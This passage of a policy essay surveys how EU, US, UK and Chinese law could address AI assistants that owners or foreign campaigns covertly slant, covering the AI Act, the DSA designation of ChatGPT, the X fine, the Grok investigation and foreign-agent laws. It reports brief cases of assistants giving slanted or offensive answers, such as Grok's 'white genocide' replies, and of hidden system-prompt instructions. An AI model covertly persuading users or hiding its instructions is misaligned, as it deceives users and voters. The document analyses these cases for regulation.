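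Most of the EU's AI Act became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can now demand documents from a model's maker and evaluate the model. These powers are useful against an owner who slants an assistant, because the public summary describes data only in broad terms. It would not show 200 slanted fine-tuning examples, but an investigator could ask for them.

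These duties hardly touch the altered model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies a model takes on its maker's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a given model, computing is roughly proportional to the amount of text processed. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the threshold would be about 5 trillion. Rozado's second RightWingGPT needed two passes through 6.8 million tokens. The same training on Llama 3 would use

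13.6 million / 5 trillion = 0.0000027

of the threshold, or about one part in 370,000. A threshold this high spares hobbyists a lot of paperwork, but it also exempts almost anyone who slants a downloaded model.

### Risk duties for large assistants

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on "very large" platforms and search engines. Peers (2026) describes these as services that 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, visit each month. Their providers must assess the risks the services create, take reasonable measures against them, pay for a yearly independent audit and give researchers access to data. The risks include harm to elections and public debate, so a model's slant can count as a risk even if every answer it gives is legal.

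ChatGPT is the first assistant with this status. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT was a very large search engine and had until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, so they don't yet apply in early December 2026. The Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*, updated on 6 November, lists ChatGPT's search function with 159.1 million monthly users in the EU and includes no other assistant. Grok comes under the DSA through X, which is on the list. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reports the Commission's view that large models could fall under the law if they are part of a designated service.

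Lawyers disagree about how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that it covers the part that retrieves pages but not the part that converses. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the chat function may count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. If Stan is right, the Commission could question OpenAI about one-sided sources, but perhaps not about a slant in the weights that appears when search is off.

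Researchers will gain two rights. Qualifying researchers, including those at nonprofits, can request data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, though this may yield little because most conversations are private. Researchers vetted by a national authority can request internal data if they are studying systemic risks. They could ask for the history of the system prompt, or figures on how often people ask about an election. No outside audit has had such data. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the research group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

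### The fine on X and the Grok investigation

Neither of the Commission's two main actions against X is about political slant, though its actions against the company are often cited as proof that the EU already polices it. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Commission found the paid blue checkmark deceptive, the advertising archive inadequate, and X at fault for denying researchers access to public data. All three findings concern openness and do not depend on which opinions X carries.

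The European Commission opened its Grok investigation on 26 January 2026. The investigation covers illegal content, such as sexualised images of real people, and whether X assessed the risks before adding Grok's functions (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The stated grounds do not include Grok's "white genocide" replies or its praise of Hitler. The Commission had published no preliminary findings by 6 November, and Vergnolle still described the case as open on 3 December (*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026).

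The investigation could nevertheless determine how the DSA applies to a slanted assistant. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports listed Grok as a risk. If a company can leave its assistant out of the report, its auditors and the Commission have no account of the assistant's political risks to check. A ruling that X had to include Grok because of illegal images would also require X to assess Grok's effect on elections.

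X and Musk have asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and in September 2026 the US government applied to join the case on their side. In *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the US Department of Justice objects mainly that the Commission treated Musk and his separate companies as one provider, ignoring the legal boundaries between them. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that the EU has "a solid case" (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

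The dispute over who counts as the provider also affects the maximum fine for a slanted assistant, because a DSA fine can reach 6% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover. If a social network had a turnover of €2.5 billion and its owner's whole group had €25 billion (both invented figures), the maximum would be €150 million if the court counted only the network as the provider, or €1.5 billion if it counted the whole group.

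### The ban on manipulation

Since February 2025 the AI Act has also prohibited "harmful AI-based manipulation and deception", as the European Commission's *AI Act* summarises it. This sounds like a ban on deliberate slant, but Article 5 of the Act sets four conditions:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
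3. People therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

An assistant with secret instructions to favour a candidate could meet the first condition. The third is harder to prove, because covert persuasion changed people's views little in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues. The fourth is harder still, because a court would have to accept that voting for a different lawful candidate is a significant harm. The Commission's guidelines on the ban deal mainly with physical, psychological and economic harm. A false message about where to vote fits the ban better than a flattering portrait of a candidate. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so courts will probably read the conditions strictly.

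A more relevant part of the Act classes AI systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Even then, they will depend on the purpose that the maker states in its instructions and advertising, and an owner who secretly slants a general assistant won't state an intent to influence votes.

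### Promises to customers and the First Amendment

In the United States, the Constitution protects most slanted speech from government restriction. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media feeds, the Supreme Court wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance. Courts have not settled whether a language model's answers count as its owner's speech. The argument that they do is strongest when the slant is deliberate. An owner who admits ordering a slant may therefore have better constitutional protection than one who calls it an accident, because the answers express what the owner wanted to convey.

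Consumer-protection law avoids part of this problem because it punishes false descriptions of a product. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choice. That could include calling an assistant politically neutral after secretly instructing it to favour a party. Calling it "maximally truth-seeking" is closer to ordinary boasting and would be harder to challenge. Companies could avoid such cases by no longer promising neutrality, which would at least leave users better informed.

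This law could also apply to the altered model if the uploader sells it or lies about where it came from. It would do little against a free model with an honest but uninformative description.

### Rules for content

The AI Act's labelling duties apply from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). An assistant must tell people they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. Makers of generative systems must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. A publisher must disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

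CopyCop should label its articles under this rule, since it appears to publish them without anyone reading them first. The Act covers operators abroad when people in the EU use the output. But a campaign that already hides its owners, location and funding will not label its articles voluntarily. Honest publishers will comply, and readers may then assume that a person wrote any article without a label.

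The duty to identify an assistant as AI does not address slant, and the AI label that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested did not make people noticeably harder to influence. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) notes that the guidelines also address open-source providers, so whoever uploads an altered model may have to mark its output. The mark would show that the text is machine-made, but not that someone had altered the model.

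Regulators can use the DSA against a foreign campaign by acting on the platforms that carry its posts. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta had not done enough against fraudulent advertisements, partly because it was weak at detecting fake accounts that post them in bulk (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The same reasoning could apply to fake accounts that spread political stories, though that harm is harder to measure than money stolen from customers.

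Britain's Online Safety Act similarly requires platforms to assess the risk that people use them for certain serious crimes, including foreign interference, and to remove content involving those crimes when they learn of it. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The Act covers search services as well as services where users share content, so it can apply to an assistant that searches the web. The Act does not require political balance, and it is usually legal for owners to slant their own services.

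Since September 2025, China has required AI-generated text, images and sound to carry a visible label and a hidden one in the file that identifies the service that produced the content. Platforms must check for these labels and mark suspected AI content themselves. The rules are stricter than the European system and give readers useful information, but they also help a government that punishes political speech find out where a text came from.

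### Rules for the hidden sponsor

Laws against hidden sponsors work best against foreign campaigns, because a government can prove who paid without judging whether the articles were fair. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government to register, disclose their contracts and label their material. The public knows about Clock Tower X's plan to influence GPT's answers on Israel's behalf because of this law.

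The law depends on U.S. authorities being able to reach the person involved. A contractor in Washington will usually register, but Dougan in Moscow has no reason to. Deliberate violations can bring up to five years in prison, but in February 2025 the Justice Department told prosecutors to limit criminal charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage, so a covert propaganda contract might no longer lead to charges.

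Britain's offence of foreign interference, in the National Security Act 2023, is broader and carries up to 14 years in prison. A person can commit it by using misrepresentation for a foreign power, or with its backing, while intending to affect political processes or being reckless about doing so. Misrepresentation includes lying about one's identity or purpose, and presenting true information in a misleading way. The last part is unusual, and it matters because a campaign can slant its articles without printing a falsehood. But prosecutors must prove the link to a foreign power, so the offence does not cover a private owner who acts alone.

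When suspects are out of reach, governments can target their money and infrastructure. American and European sanctions on the people behind CopyCop make it illegal for most businesses in those jurisdictions to serve them. In September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 internet domains from Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that had imitated real newspapers. The department relied on laws against money laundering and trademark abuse, so it did not have to prove that any article was false. Each seizure breaks the links that people have already shared, although new domains are cheap.

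### Choosing a tool for each case

| Tool | An owner slants its assistant | A foreign campaign runs its own model | An altered model on a sharing site |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: duties for general-purpose models | Lets the Commission demand documents | No practical effect | Alteration is usually far too small to count |
| DSA: risk duties | Strong on paper, if the service is very large | Works through the platforms that carry the posts | Covers the largest app stores, but no model-sharing site |
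| AI Act: ban on manipulation | Needs proof of significant harm | Same, with nobody within reach to fine | Same |
| AI Act: labels | Tell users it is AI, not that it is slanted | The campaign will ignore them | Do not reveal the alteration |
| US consumer-protection law | Works if the company promised neutrality | Little use | Works if the uploader sells it or lies about its origin |
| Foreign-agent laws, interference offence, sanctions | Only if a foreign state is involved | Best fit | Only if a foreign state is involved |
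| China's content rules | Punish slants the state dislikes and require its own | Do not cover services offered only abroad | Bind companies that offer it to the Chinese public |

Regulation covers the altered model least. No model-sharing site is on the Commission's list of very large services, and editing a model to give a false answer about the moon landing breaks no law. The developer whose name the uploader imitated may have the best legal claim, under trademark law. Otherwise, regulators depend on the site's own rules. If someone turns the model into an app, regulators can go through Apple's and Google's app stores, which are on the list.

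When regulators act against an owner, the main problem is that enforcement takes much longer than an election campaign, which lasts weeks. By 6 November 2026, the European Commission had fined three companies under the Digital Services Act: X, Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million). Each fine came between 19 and 28 months after proceedings opened.

Regulators have faster tools, though. In April 2024 the European Commission announced that it intended to suspend a rewards scheme in TikTok Lite, and two days later TikTok suspended the scheme itself. The Commission can also order a company to preserve evidence, as it did with TikTok in December 2024 over Romania's election. Such an order would be especially useful for an assistant, because prompts change within minutes and companies withdraw old models. A regulator that suspects a slant should have the company preserve every version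 of the system prompt, the block lists and the model before starting the slower work of proving it.

### Whether the law should require neutrality

All these tools leave a private owner free to slant an assistant openly, and some critics want the law to forbid that too. Their best argument is that users can't protect themselves from a slant they can't see. Few people in Salvi and colleagues' book-buying experiment noticed the hidden bias. If a few companies' assistants come to answer most political questions, a slant in one of them could matter more than a newspaper's editorial line, which readers at least know about.

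British broadcasting shows that a neutrality rule can work in a democracy. The Communications Act 2003 requires news to be impartial and bars a channel's owner from using the channel to air their views on political controversies. The regulator, Ofcom, requires "due" impartiality, which means impartiality appropriate to the subject, so a broadcaster need not give a falsehood equal time.

Ofcom, the UK broadcasting regulator, can watch the same programme that viewers saw, but an assistant gives each user different answers in private. An inspector would need to ask thousands of questions to prove a subtle slant, and would still have to decide which claims were false. Any official who defines neutrality for every assistant also gains more power over political information than any single assistant's owner has.

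A second camp would let companies choose their models' politics but make them disclose what they have done to the models and let outsiders check. This doesn't require anyone to define neutrality. A court would have to decide only whether the company hid an instruction, which documents can prove. Disclosure may also help users, since a full notice halved a chatbot's influence in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study.

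Disclosure fails if the company controls what it discloses. xAI published its prompts but left out an important line, and X omitted Grok from its risk reports. DSA audits have a related weakness, because the company chooses and pays the auditor. Letting researchers access data themselves is a better safeguard, and such access was one of the three issues on which X lost its case. In the United States, disclosure rules can also conflict with the First Amendment. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required platforms to report how they handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

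People who favor leaving the problem to competition point out that switching assistants is easy, that users caught Grok's crude slants within hours, and that the measured harm from covert persuasion is small. Their strongest argument is that a bad neutrality rule could shift more voters than one slanted assistant. If a company serves a tenth of the voters who use assistants and shifts its own users by one percentage point, the shift across all those voters is 0.1 points, and rivals with other views may offset it. A bad rule that slants every assistant the same way by the same amount would shift those voters by the full point, and no rival could offer anything different.

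Competition works less well when customers can't judge what they are buying. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people with the slanted assistant used it about as much as everyone else. Many people use whatever assistant came with their phone or social network, and some will prefer one slanted toward their own views. Speakers of small languages may have few good assistants to choose from.

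Disclosure has the strongest case of the three if the law covers instructions, fine-tuning data and excluded sources, and if someone outside the company can verify what it discloses. Disclosure also helps competition, since customers can reject a slant only if they know about it. A strict neutrality rule is easier to justify for an assistant that a government runs or buys for public use, because the public cannot choose another supplier.

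### When the government has a slant of its own

President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, is an example of a purchasing rule. It applies only to language models that federal agencies buy, which must be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. Vendors can comply partly by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results. A vendor that breaks the terms may have to pay for replacing its model.

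Much of this is sensible, and the exception for visible judgments makes it largely a disclosure rule. But the order names diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause associated with the left, as its example of ideological dogma, and names no example from the right. A company that wants federal contracts can tell which complaints are likely to cost it money. If it changes one model for all its customers, a rule for federal offices also affects private users.

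Consumer law can serve the same purpose. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey suggested the answers might be deceptive under the state's consumer law. But a ranking of presidents is an opinion, and a company that receives such a demand may find it cheaper to change the answer than to defend it.

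Europe's system carries the same risk in a milder form. The Commission enforces the DSA but also has political interests, and the law's phrase "negative effects on civic discourse" is vague. The Commission's fine on X is based on conduct that anyone can check, and X can challenge it in court. A future case based on Grok's opinions would be much harder to defend.

China's content rules and the accompanying refusal tests are meant to enforce the state's slant, so a company that made its assistant even-handed about the Communist Party would be breaking the law.

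Democratic governments could lower the risk of political pressure on companies by regulating conduct, such as hiding an instruction or falsely claiming neutrality, and by having a body that ministers cannot direct enforce the rules. They could also require companies to publish every official request to change an assistant's political answers, in the same log as changes to the system prompt. American law already forbids some of this pressure. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. But a company may not want to sue the government that regulates it, and outsiders cannot object to pressure they don't know about.
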